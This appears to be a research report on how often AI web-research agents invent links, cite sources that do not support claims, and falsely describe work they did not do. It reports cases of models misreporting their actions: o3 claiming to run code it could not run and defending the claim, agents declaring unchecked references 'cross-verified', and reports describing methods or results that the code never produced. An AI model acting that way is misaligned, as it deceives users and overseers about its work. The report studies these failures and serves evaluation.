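Rao and colleagues aren't justified in calling their rates conservative lower bounds, because some errors in the test push the rates up.

The main source of error is gaps in the archive. If a real page disappears before the Wayback Machine saves it, the test counts its address as invented. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote, but its methods section says that incomplete coverage makes invented addresses look like real pages that have since disappeared, which would lower the measured rates of invented addresses. That can happen only in unusual cases, such as when the archive has saved an error page at the address.

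Nobody knows how many real pages the test mislabelled in this way. Archive coverage varies between sites and languages, and some of the questions were in Chinese. Google's product cited over a hundred addresses per question, so it may have reached more obscure pages that the archive had missed. If so, the test overstates its rate of nonexistent pages more than it does for the other systems.

The timing of the test and its handling of connection errors could also inflate the rates. The team checked reports that other researchers had collected earlier, so some pages may have disappeared in between. It also counted failed connections as non-resolving, so a live page that failed to connect would count as invented if the archive had no copy. When the team later opened 65 addresses with connection errors in a real browser, it judged that 52% were not dead.

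Other errors push the rates down. Some sites send the code for a successful request even when they display an error page, so the test counts made-up addresses on those sites as working. *ScholarEval* (2025), which presents a system for evaluating research ideas, reports that a manual check of links found many publishers returning either a success code or error 403 for addresses that did not lead to the cited paper.

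The test never counts a 403 response as a failure, so an invented address on a publisher's site that returns 403 would go unnoticed. Rao and colleagues defend this choice with a browser check, in which 99.7% of 383 addresses that had returned 403 were "not dead". But for 84% of the 383, the browser reached only a paywall, a block on automated visitors or something similar, which shows that the site is running but not that the page exists.

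The range of 3–13% is best treated as an estimate, because there are errors in both directions and their size is unknown. The gap between the two deep research products is harder to attribute to error. Archive gaps and similar errors could account for all of it only if they had caused about 1,100 of the addresses from Google's product to be mislabelled.

### Letting the agent check its links

Rao and colleagues turned a simpler version of their test into a free tool called urlhealth, which an agent can use while it works. As PyPI's *urlhealth* explains, the tool requests an address and returns one of four verdicts:

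- Live: the page loads.
- Dead: the server reports that there is no such page (error 404), but the Wayback Machine has a copy.
- Likely hallucinated: the server returns error 404 and the archive has no copy.
- Unknown: anything else, including error 403 and failed connections.

Three models answered 435 of the expert questions using the tool, which let them check and replace their links over several rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 checked links in the same turn as they searched. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to check them in a separate turn because Google's interface did not allow both at once.

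| Model | Non-resolving without the tool | Non-resolving with the tool | Unknown with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

All three models therefore ended below 1% on the paper's main measure. The improvement is probably real, but the measure makes the result look better than it is because it leaves out unknown links. In a browser check of 600 unknown links from the earlier test, 11% were dead. If the same share is dead here, counting them would add about two percentage points for Claude and GPT-5.1.

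The paper's detailed breakdown also gives a higher figure for GPT-5.1, with 1.8% of links likely hallucinated and another 0.6% dead. Those percentages cover all the addresses the model proposed, perhaps including some it later removed, but the paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures. GPT-5.1 also had far fewer addresses per question with the tool (11.1) than in the main test (46.4), so some of its improvement may come from counting a narrower set of links.

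A model must also act on the tool's verdicts. In a preliminary experiment, the much smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses it had flagged. After as many as 14 rounds, 48 invented addresses remained, and 7.5% of the links in the model's final answers were not live.

A scaffold could prevent the problem more directly by allowing an agent to cite only pages it has opened. Rao and colleagues recommend this for future work and note that an older OpenAI system, WebGPT, already collected its references this way. The scaffold would compare each cited address with those in the trace and reject any that did not match. This needs no archive and works even when a site blocks automated visitors. Neither approach ensures that a cited page supports the claim.

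Citations remain a weak point in newer models with web search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) tested models on hard questions about law, medicine, research and coding. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with thinking still failed on about 30% of claims. That figure includes both references that don't exist and real ones that don't support the claim, so the rate of invented references alone must be lower.

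### Invented references in published work

Invented references also end up in published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that four large collections of research papers gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. The collections were the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

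Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, searching for each title in academic databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references also fail this search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team measured how often this happened before language models came into wide use and counted only the later increase as invented. By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. For the annual total, the team assumed that these trends continued until December.

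This method estimates a total without showing which references are invented, and it would also count references that failed to match for any other new reason. Zhao and colleagues consider the total conservative because they accepted titles with minor errors. They also found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested the authors had used a language model.

Studies that count individual fabricated references can find far lower rates. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that checked about 97 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 biomedical papers. That is about 1 in 24,000 references, compared with Zhao and colleagues' figure of about 1 in 370 for PubMed Central in August 2025. The *Lancet* study covers a longer period, including years when the problem was rarer. It also checked only references with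 a standard identifier, which many invented references presumably lack.

The increase also appears in smaller studies. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

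Existing checks catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references through to journal publication, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Web-research agents did not produce all of these references, and nobody knows what share they did produce. Authors can also get false references from a chatbot with no search tool. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, before Google and OpenAI launched their deep research products, so those products cannot have started it.

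The same uncertainty applies to a report on customer experience and AI agents that the consulting firm KPMG published in October 2025. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero, which sells a citation-checking tool, found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 were altered versions of real sources, often with a paraphrased title or the wrong author, and 12 were too vague to identify. KPMG withdrew the report after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations disputed its claims about them, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool was involved, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of its use as unconfirmed. The citations contained no web addresses, so this is a case of garbled references rather than invented links.

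Another GPTZero investigation found that almost all the links in the resource list of a 2025 EY Canada report on loyalty-scheme fraud were broken or fake. One entry cited a nonexistent McKinsey report and linked to McKinsey's home page. Because the home page loads, a tool like urlhealth would accept the link. The same false reference had appeared in a blog post six months earlier. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity later repeated claims from EY's report when GPTZero asked them about loyalty fraud. An agent can therefore pass on a false reference that it found on a real page.

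## How often do real sources fail to support the claims attached to them?

Web-research agents more often cite a real page that doesn't support the claim than a page that never existed. In tests of systems from 2025 and 2026, the share of claims or citations that failed ranged from about 10% to about 60%. Much of that range comes from the studies counting differently.

Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from the category of academic search tools that includes Elicit and Consensus. The tools almost never invented a reference, because ordinary code checks each citation against real papers. But they did cite real papers for claims those papers don't support.

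### Checking one sentence

Suppose the report on chess accounts contains this made-up sentence, followed by a link to the July post: "Chess.com closed 14 grandmasters' accounts in June and 11 in July, after it introduced a new detection system." A checker splits the sentence into three claims and looks for each one in the July post, then searches the other pages the agent retrieved for any claims the post doesn't contain.

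| Claim | In the cited July post? | On another retrieved page? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 accounts closed in July | Yes | No need to look | Supported |
| 14 accounts closed in June | No | Yes, in the June post | Misattribution |
| A new detection system came first | No | No | Fabrication |

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) defines citation faithfulness as the share of cited claims that their own sources support, which here is one in three. It also measures claim groundedness, the share of all claims that any outside evidence supports. That share is two in three here if the checker looks only at the retrieved pages.

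Neither measure shows whether a claim is true. Chess.com might have introduced a new detection system even though the agent never read about one. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests agents on investment research, found a report that gave the correct price of $35 billion for one company's purchase of another but cited a page that apparently never existed. Another report said that Britain's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the timetable on the regulator's case page, which the report cited, gives the date as 3 November. Overall, 10–20% of the claims in the reports could not be verified from their citations.

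The label "fabrication" can also overstate how much the agent invented. If the agent swaps the two monthly figures, no page supports either claim as worded, so the checker labels both claims as fabrications even though both numbers are real.

### DeepHalluBench

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, used their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, to apply this kind of check to whole runs by six agents. The figures below are from a later revision of the January 2026 paper.

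The team sorts hallucinations into four types, using the word more broadly than usual:

- Grounding: the agent makes a claim that its sources do not support, through either fabrication or misattribution.
- Noise-induced: the agent retrieves relevant evidence and underuses it.
- Intent: the agent ignores a restriction in the question or takes steps that stray from it.
- Propagation: the agent bases a later step on an earlier hallucination.

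Commercial products do not supply tidy logs, so the team rebuilt each run from what the product shows its users. Software then extracted the claims, both from the final report and from the summaries the agent wrote along the way. In 20 runs that the team checked by hand, there were about 286 claims per run. The software checked grounding as follows:

1. It searches the cited pages for a report claim, or everything the agent has retrieved for an interim claim. It divides the pages into passages of 15 sentences and keeps up to five that best match the claim.
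2. A small model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, reads the passages. If it is more than 99% confident that one of them supports the claim, the claim passes. Otherwise a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides.
3. If a cited claim fails, the software searches all the other retrieved pages. Support on one of those makes it a misattribution, and no support anywhere makes it a fabrication.
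4. If an interim claim fails, the software compares it with earlier claims that passed, because it may be a reasonable inference from them. If they don't back it up either, it counts as a fabrication.

| Agent | Fabrication | Misattribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% |
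| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Salesforce (open source) | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% |

Four of the agents have almost the same combined rate of fabrication and misattribution, but the mix differs. OpenAI's product fabricated about twice as often as it misattributed, while Perplexity's misattributed slightly more often than it fabricated. Salesforce's agent had one of the lowest fabrication rates and by far the highest misattribution rate. An agent can therefore stick fairly closely to what it has read and still cite it poorly. Misattributions should be easier to repair than fabrications, because the agent has already retrieved the right page.

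The misattribution rates probably understate how often someone who clicks on a link in a report will find that the source doesn't support the claim. They are percentages of all claims, including interim claims that have no citation and so can't be misattributed.

### Why these are not everyday rates

Zhan and colleagues chose questions to provoke errors. They started with 322 questions from three existing benchmarks and had two other open-source agents attempt them all. From each benchmark they kept the 25 questions with the highest average hallucination scores. They added 25 questions altered so that no answer existed. Agents should make fewer unsupported claims on ordinary questions, though the study doesn't show how many fewer.

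Each question's selection score was a plain average of the four types of hallucination, so a question could qualify mainly because agents ignored its restrictions or overlooked evidence rather than made unsupported claims. This makes it harder to guess how much the selection raised the grounding rates.

The checking method introduces its own errors. The team told the language model to count doubtful claims as supported, which lowers the rates. But a claim counts as fabricated if its evidence was on a page that the product read but did not show, or in a passage that the search missed, which raises them. The paper also cites 2025 versions of all six agents, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

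### Stricter tests of finished reports

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTRACE*, audited AI search engines and deep research products on eight measures based on failures that users and researchers had already identified. The method splits each answer into statements and builds two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid marks the sources that each statement cites, and the other marks the sources that support it. Comparing the grids gives the citation accuracy:

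citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations

Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems, so between 20% and 60% of citations failed to support their claims. The deep research modes were less overconfident and could cite thoroughly, but Venkit and colleagues still found that large fractions of their statements were unsupported. A report with a link for every sentence can therefore look better sourced than it is.

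Newer models have the same weakness. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models in one web-research agent at the consulting firm PwC. Their software paired each sentence with the pages it cited and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model judged the last two. The table shows eight of the models.

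| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

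Clicking a link and glancing at the page would catch few of these failures, because the page nearly always loads and is usually about the right subject. Newer model versions were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

The paper gives a total of 130 questions, but each model may have been tested on only 30, because the share of questions for which each produced a valid cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth (83.3%, 93.3%, 96.7% and so on). If so, the support rates for the two models without reasoning training, Llama 4 Maverick (34.3%) and Pixtral Large (51.4%), come from about nine and five reports, respectively, which is too little data to compare them with reasoning models.

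Several choices in the design make the test strict:

- A fact fails if the judge is uncertain about it, the opposite of the rule in DeepHalluBench.
- A link at the end of a passage counts as the source for every earlier sentence there that has no link of its own, even if the model meant it to cover only the last.
- The software scores each pairing of a sentence and a source separately. If a sentence cites two pages and each supports half of it, both pairings can fail.
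- For the relevance check, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page. If the fact check used the same shortened text, it would have missed any support further down.

The studies therefore measure different things, and their rates can't be averaged.

| Study | What it counts | Share that fails |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep FinResearch Bench* | Claims in investment reports | 10–20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | All claims in a run, on questions chosen to provoke errors | 22–32% |
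| Venkit and colleagues | Citations in finished answers | 20–60% |
| Onweller and colleagues, 11 leading models | Pairings of a sentence and a source | 23–61% |

Support can also be partial, so some disagreement over whether a source supports a claim is unavoidable. For example, a source may report a finding for one group of patients while the agent states it for everyone. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) tries a prompt meant to prevent this overreach. The prompt tells agents to state the conditions behind each finding, to avoid merging separate findings, and not to choose a side silently when sources disagree. A lenient judge would probably pass many of the claims this prompt targets, while a strict one would fail them.

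### Where the errors arise

Cited pages are relevant more often than they support the claim, which suggests that many of the errors happen after the search. The agent usually finds a page on the right subject, then gets a detail wrong or attaches the wrong link when it writes.

Onweller and colleagues also found that support fell as agents searched more. They tested seven caps on the number of tool calls, from 2 to 150. From the lowest cap to the highest, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. At every cap, the links worked and the pages were relevant in more than 92% of cases. The team attributes the drop to information overload, meaning that a model with more pages in its context is more likely to mix up their facts.

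That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. After two tool calls, an agent has little material and may write a shorter report with simpler claims, which are easier to support. The experiment also covered only two models. Opus 4.6 scored 83.9% on relevance in the main test, below its lowest score in this experiment, so the two tests presumably used different questions or settings.

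*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by tracing errors back through deep research systems in which several agents pass information to one another. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, such as relying on material that had arrived without a source, dropping a citation, or giving one that did not cover the whole claim. The orchestrator's citation mistakes therefore account for about 58% of all the errors in AI-Q's reports (0.847 × 0.69 ≈ 0.58).

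So a better search tool alone would not fix most of AI-Q's errors. Improving the orchestrator is more promising, but the gains so far are modest. Two simple changes raised citation recall (roughly, the share of statements that their citations support) by 5% without making the reports worse. A stronger model may not be enough either. Zhan and colleagues report that the failure patterns in their study persisted when they tried one.

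A study of a different task also points to mix-ups in writing. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) checked the numbers in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments against the agents' files. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but were not what the text said they were. For example, some agents reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of a single run as the average of several. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers put the share of such mix-ups at 81%. They could not show that any of the other six numbers had been made up.

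Web reports may have a different mix of errors, since the study looked only at numbers and an agent's own files are tidier than a hundred web pages. Still, many of the "fabrications" in DeepHalluBench may also be real details attached to the wrong thing. We can't tell from the published rates, because the benchmark checks only whether a source supports the claim as worded.

### Can the automated judges be trusted?

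Checking hundreds of claims per report by hand is slow, so these studies rely heavily on language models to judge them. Zhan and colleagues tested their claim checker on two datasets that people had already labelled. It was right on 95.2% of claims in FEVER, which has short statements to check against Wikipedia, and on 87.3% in SciFact-Open, which uses scientific claims and abstracts.

The FEVER result may be slightly too high, because the small model that makes the first pass was trained on FEVER data, as its name indicates. This probably made little difference, though, because the large model alone scored 93.3% on a sample of FEVER claims, against 94.0% for the two together.

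Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, were much more pessimistic about language models as judges. They had a language model plant one flaw in each of a set of runs and reports by research agents, leaving everything else unchanged. Two trained annotators confirmed that the flaw was in the edited version and not in the original. Of the resulting 472 pairs, 140 had a flaw in the reasoning, 132 in the use of tools and 200 in the final report. Each of 14 judge models scored both versions and succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

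The best judge in each category succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning flaws, 54.5% of tool-use flaws and 47.5% of report flaws. On report flaws that concerned faithfulness to the evidence, GPT-5.3-Codex had the best result at 51.8%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 37.3%.

These figures are below the roughly 50% that a judge would get by picking one version of each pair at random, largely because ties count as failures. A judge that gives both versions four out of five, for example, fails. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning flaws, almost certainly because it nearly always gave both versions the same score. The test shows that judges often miss flaws, not that they prefer flawed reports.

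The judges in the two studies also had very different tasks. DeepHalluBench's checker receives one claim and a few passages chosen for their similarity to it, and gives a yes-or-no verdict. In the main test by Wang and colleagues, the judges read an entire report or run, and their score had to reflect one small, plausible flaw of a kind nobody had pointed out to them. Some of the flaws, such as poor expression or drifting off topic, had nothing to do with sources.

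When Wang and colleagues had judges score small chunks instead of whole reports, the share of report flaws caught rose from 38.0% to 55.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 32.5% to 56.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judging claim by claim therefore works better, and this difference in method explains part of the gap between the studies. But the judges still missed more than two-fifths of the flaws. FEVER's short statements about Wikipedia are probably easier to check than a subtly altered passage in a research report. Language models also fell short on *PROBE*, a benchmark that tests each stage of hallucination detection separately, even when they were given the correct information.

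DeepHalluBench's accuracy on real research reports is therefore probably lower than its FEVER score, but nobody knows by how much. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly measure how much real support their checker misses in agents' runs. They audited 20 runs by hand, and the share of items with discrepancies fell from 71% to about 4% over three rounds of improvements. But the audit covered other parts of the system, such as how it splits up claims, and the team apparently measured the improvement on the same 20 runs it had used to make the changes.

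A test in medicine helps to show how a judge's mistakes could distort a published rate. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) had experts review 100 claims that an automated checker had accepted, without telling them the verdicts. They found 95 correct, and the study estimates that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. A published rate also depends on how many of a checker's alarms are false. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a checker flags 20% of a report's claims but is right about only half of those, and that 3.2% of the claims it accepts are wrong, as in the medical test. The true share of bad claims would then be about 13%:

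0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.032 ≈ 0.126

The web studies' checkers may have quite different error rates. But the example shows that a judge can be right about most claims and still greatly overstate the failure rate, because most claims are supported and wrongly flagging even a small share of them adds many false failures.

Human checkers also make mistakes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from research reports, including some whose correct verdicts the team already knew. Working without help, the specialists got only 60.8% of those right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after rounds in which they reviewed disputed verdicts along with the evidence. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to calibrate their judge. Given how often the unaided specialists erred, that review is a fairly weak safeguard unless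 the reviewers were unusually careful.

Disagreement between automated judges can at least help people choose which claims to check. In the cardiology study, a second automated judge disputed some claims the checker had accepted. Experts found errors in 27.3% of the disputed claims, compared with 2.2% of accepted claims picked at random. All five errors they found were small distortions, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.

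## Do agents report work they did not do?

Web-research agents sometimes describe searches, calculations and checks that they never did. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 made far fewer such claims than o3. But an August 2026 audit of newer models, on tasks that included experiments, found that most runs still ended in a report that misdescribed the work.

False claims about what an agent did are harder to catch than false claims about the world. If the chess report gives the wrong number of closures for July, a reader can open the July post and see the mistake. But if it says that the agent read all twelve posts when it opened only nine, the reader would have to check the trace to find out, because no web page contradicts the claim and the total may still be right.

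### The code that o3 could not run

The best-known examples come from *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which the research lab Transluce published in April 2025. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often told users that it had run some. In one conversation, it claimed that it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro and had copied the numbers into its answer.

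OpenAI's o3 has falsely claimed to run code and defended the claim when challenged. When a user asked for a large prime number, o3 produced one and said it had tested the number with a program. The user pointed out that the number wasn't prime. o3 blamed a copying error, then said it could not recover the original number because it had closed the program. Transluce found such false claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

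Transluce suggested several possible causes:

- Imitation: people who explain how they got a number often mention running code, and the model learned from their writing.
- Reward: training that scores only the final answer may encourage a model to guess and sound sure, much as some benchmarks do.
- A missing tool: o3 learned to work with a code tool and may carry on as if it had one.
- Deleted reasoning: OpenAI's system removes the chain of thought from earlier turns. When a user asks how o3 got a number, the model can see its answer but not the reasoning behind it.

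The study did not test these causes against each other. Deleted reasoning might explain why o3 invented further details under questioning, but it can't explain inventions in the first answer, because the model still has its reasoning when it writes that answer. A simple test would be to leave the reasoning in the context and ask the same questions again.

It is also hard to tell whether a model makes false claims about its work because training rewarded them or because it imitates human writing. A claim to have checked a result might impress a grader who can't see the run. But o3 has also claimed to need a weekend for reading that took it under a minute. That claim is unlikely to please anyone, so it looks more like the model writing what a person in its place might say.

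### Broken tools and missing images

In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had completed tasks when it hadn't. The company calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This definition doesn't require intent to mislead.

To reduce the problem, OpenAI trained the thinking version of GPT-5 on partly or wholly impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. OpenAI then compared the model with o3 in similar situations. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

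| Test | What the model faced | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tools | A question that calls for browsing, with the tools disabled or returning errors | 61% | 11% |
| Missing images | Questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, with every image removed | 87% | 9% |
| Impossible coding tasks | An obstacle the model could not remove, such as having no network access | 47% | 17% |

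In the browsing test, which is the closest to web research, o3 usually gave a deceptive response instead of reporting that its browser had failed.

The rates fell after OpenAI changed what it rewarded, which supports the idea that rewards matter but doesn't prove it, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in other ways too. The tests also resemble GPT-5's training, so the model may do less well with faults it wasn't trained on. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark that includes unanswerable questions. GPT-5 declined to answer 53% of the questions it should have declined, up from 44% for o3.

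Everyday rates are far lower, because most tasks are possible and most tools work. OpenAI had an automated monitor read the chains of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On an internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct (its precision), and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases (its recall). If both figures held for real use, the true rates would be almost the same as the flagged ones:

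true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

o3: 4.8% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 4.6%

GPT-5: 2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 2.0%

This correction is rough because precision falls when deception is rare, and OpenAI doesn't say how common deception was in the internal dataset. The flags also cover some fairly minor cases. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them, but in many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite.

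OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, has a section on deception. For GPT-5.4, in 2026, OpenAI again measured the kinds of deception described for GPT-5 and added two that it had found in GPT-5.1. One of them is using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. A check that only counts tool calls would miss this, because the agent did call a tool.

### How often do research reports contain invented work?

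OpenAI's tests cover single responses. The most detailed classification of failures in long reports comes from *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the phone maker OPPO. The team built a benchmark called FINDER and used about 1,000 reports by research agents to develop DEFT, a list of 14 failure types.

FINDER has 100 tasks, adapted from the DeepResearch Bench questions that Rao and colleagues used to study invented addresses. Seven experts made the questions longer and more demanding, and the team added 419 checklist items for grading. For example, a one-line question about why people accept misinformation became a request for a paper of at least 6,000 words, with methodology and results sections and at least 30 peer-reviewed references.

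The team built DEFT by having five language models label failures in runs by nine agents, then merging similar labels until 51 remained. Three experts then labelled samples of the runs, discussed their disagreements and helped reduce the list to 14.

| Stage | Failure type | Meaning | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Failure to understand requirements | Misses what the user wants | 10.55% |
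| Reasoning | Lack of analytical depth | Stays on the surface of the problem | 11.09% |
| Reasoning | Limited analytical scope | Covers only part of the problem | 0.90% |
| Reasoning | Rigid planning strategy | Keeps to a plan that no longer works | 5.60% |
| Retrieval | Insufficient external information acquisition | Relies on trained knowledge instead of searching | 16.30% |
| Retrieval | Information handling deficiency | Fails to use important information it has found | 2.26% |
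| Retrieval | Information integration failure | Combines sources inconsistently | 2.91% |
| Retrieval | Information representation misalignment | Doesn't separate strong evidence from weak | 2.91% |
| Retrieval | Verification mechanism failure | Doesn't check sources or data | 8.72% |
| Generation | Redundant content piling | Repeats material to fill space | 2.51% |
| Generation | Structural organization dysfunction | Organises the report badly | 2.26% |
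| Generation | Content specification deviation | Uses the wrong format, style or tone | 10.73% |
| Generation | Deficient analytical rigor | Presents unverified conclusions too confidently | 4.31% |
| Generation | Strategic content fabrication | Invents plausible methods, data or cases | 18.95% |

Strategic content fabrication is the largest category, at 18.95% of all recorded failures. A report can have several failures, so the share of reports with fabrication could be higher or lower.

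The published scores reveal a little more about individual agents. The OPPO team converted the number of errors *E* at each stage, over 100 tasks, into a score *S*:

S = 100 × cos((E ÷ 100) × (π ÷ 2))

The error counts calculated from the generation scores are 71 for OpenAI's o3 deep research, 80 for Perplexity's deep research and 87 for Kimi K2. These counts combine all five types of generation failure, so they don't measure how often each agent made things up.

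DEFT also has no separate category for false reports of work, so the share of failures that involve them is unknown. In one run, an agent listed 24 references for a report on AI in psychotherapy. Several links were dead or led to database entries that did not exist, and some of the papers were reviews, which the user had ruled out. The agent still wrote that "all references have been cross-verified and meet the specified requirements." The team classified this as a verification failure. In another run, Perplexity's agent planned a statistical survey of the literature on corrosion, found that it could not reach the databases, and filled in every planned section anyway. The team classified this as rigid planning.

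### Is the fabrication strategic?

The main example of strategic content fabrication is an essay by Kimi K2 comparing three investors. According to the essay, the family fund of one investor, Duan Yongping, had an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. The OPPO team thinks the figure is probably invented, because detailed results for a private investor like Duan are not generally public. It describes such details as "designed to create an illusion of professional credibility".

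The evidence doesn't justify the word "strategic". It shows that the text looks more authoritative than it should, but not that the model knew it lacked the figure and decided to hide that. A model that simply continues an investment essay in the usual style would also produce an exact return and call it audited. The team found that fabrication tended to accompany poor searching, which fits either explanation.

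Better evidence would be a chain of thought in which the model notes that it has no figure and then decides to invent one. Researchers could also vary whether the model expects someone to check its work. If it invented less when it expected a check, that would suggest some form of strategy.

FINDER's tasks probably encouraged fabrication. One called for interviews with five to eight industry experts, and another for user interviews and performance benchmarks. A web-research agent usually can't conduct interviews, so it must either admit this or make something up. Agents should still refuse to invent interviews, but ordinary questions will probably lead to less fabrication than FINDER's tasks did.

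Some of the labels may also be wrong. Before the labelling, a language model wrote a report on the failures in each run. In the team's published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's report listed Bases, a feature of the note-taking app Obsidian, as an agent's invention. But Obsidian's *Changelog* (2025) announced Bases that August as a new core plugin. The report also marked as false the claim that the developer of another plugin had archived it on 28 July 2025, but a notice on the code page for RafaelGB's *Database folder plugin* gives that date. Gemini had apparently treated unfamiliar events as impossible.

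One bad example doesn't show how common such errors were. The team compared labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash with those of four experts, on reports by two agents. Agreement averaged 0.82 for one agent and 0.85 for the other on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But this comparison used only the three broad stages, so it doesn't show how reliably people or models can identify fabrication.

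### Comparing reports with the work behind them

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the logs, code and data from every run as well as the report, so they could check what the agents had done. They tested eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks drawn from recent scientific research, 800 runs in total. The tasks involved running experiments and analysing data as well as reading the web, so the paper's rates don't apply directly to ordinary deep research.

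An AI judge read the files from each run and looked for 45 kinds of failure. Five concern invented material or a mismatch between the work and the report.

| Failure | Runs affected, out of 800 |
|---|---|
| The code does something different from the method described | 577 (72.1%) |
| The report makes claims that nobody can trace to the code or logs | 484 (60.5%) |
| The report contains invented steps or citations | 312 (39.0%) |
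| The agent invents sources or uses data of unknown origin | 211 (26.4%) |
| The agent invents results, tables or charts | 125 (15.6%) |

The frequency of invented results varied most clearly by model. The judge found them in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. All three used the same scaffold, Claude Code, so the scaffold can't explain the difference. The number of runs with invented or untraceable evidence ranged from 13 for GLM-5.2 to 61 for GPT-5 mini.

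Fei and colleagues report that unsupported claims, including descriptions of procedures the code never carried out, appeared at nearly the same rate in all eight systems, including the stronger models. In their view, the agents tend to write up the work they meant to do. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent can carry a method from its early plan into the final report without checking whether it followed the plan.

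Two of the cases involve reading sources, which makes them closer to web research. DeepSeek-V4-Pro said it had coded two historical texts in full, although the page-reading tool had returned a warning that the content was cut off. It also described a separate check based on a catalogue of 44 passages, but the code contained no trace of it. An automated grader gave the result full marks.

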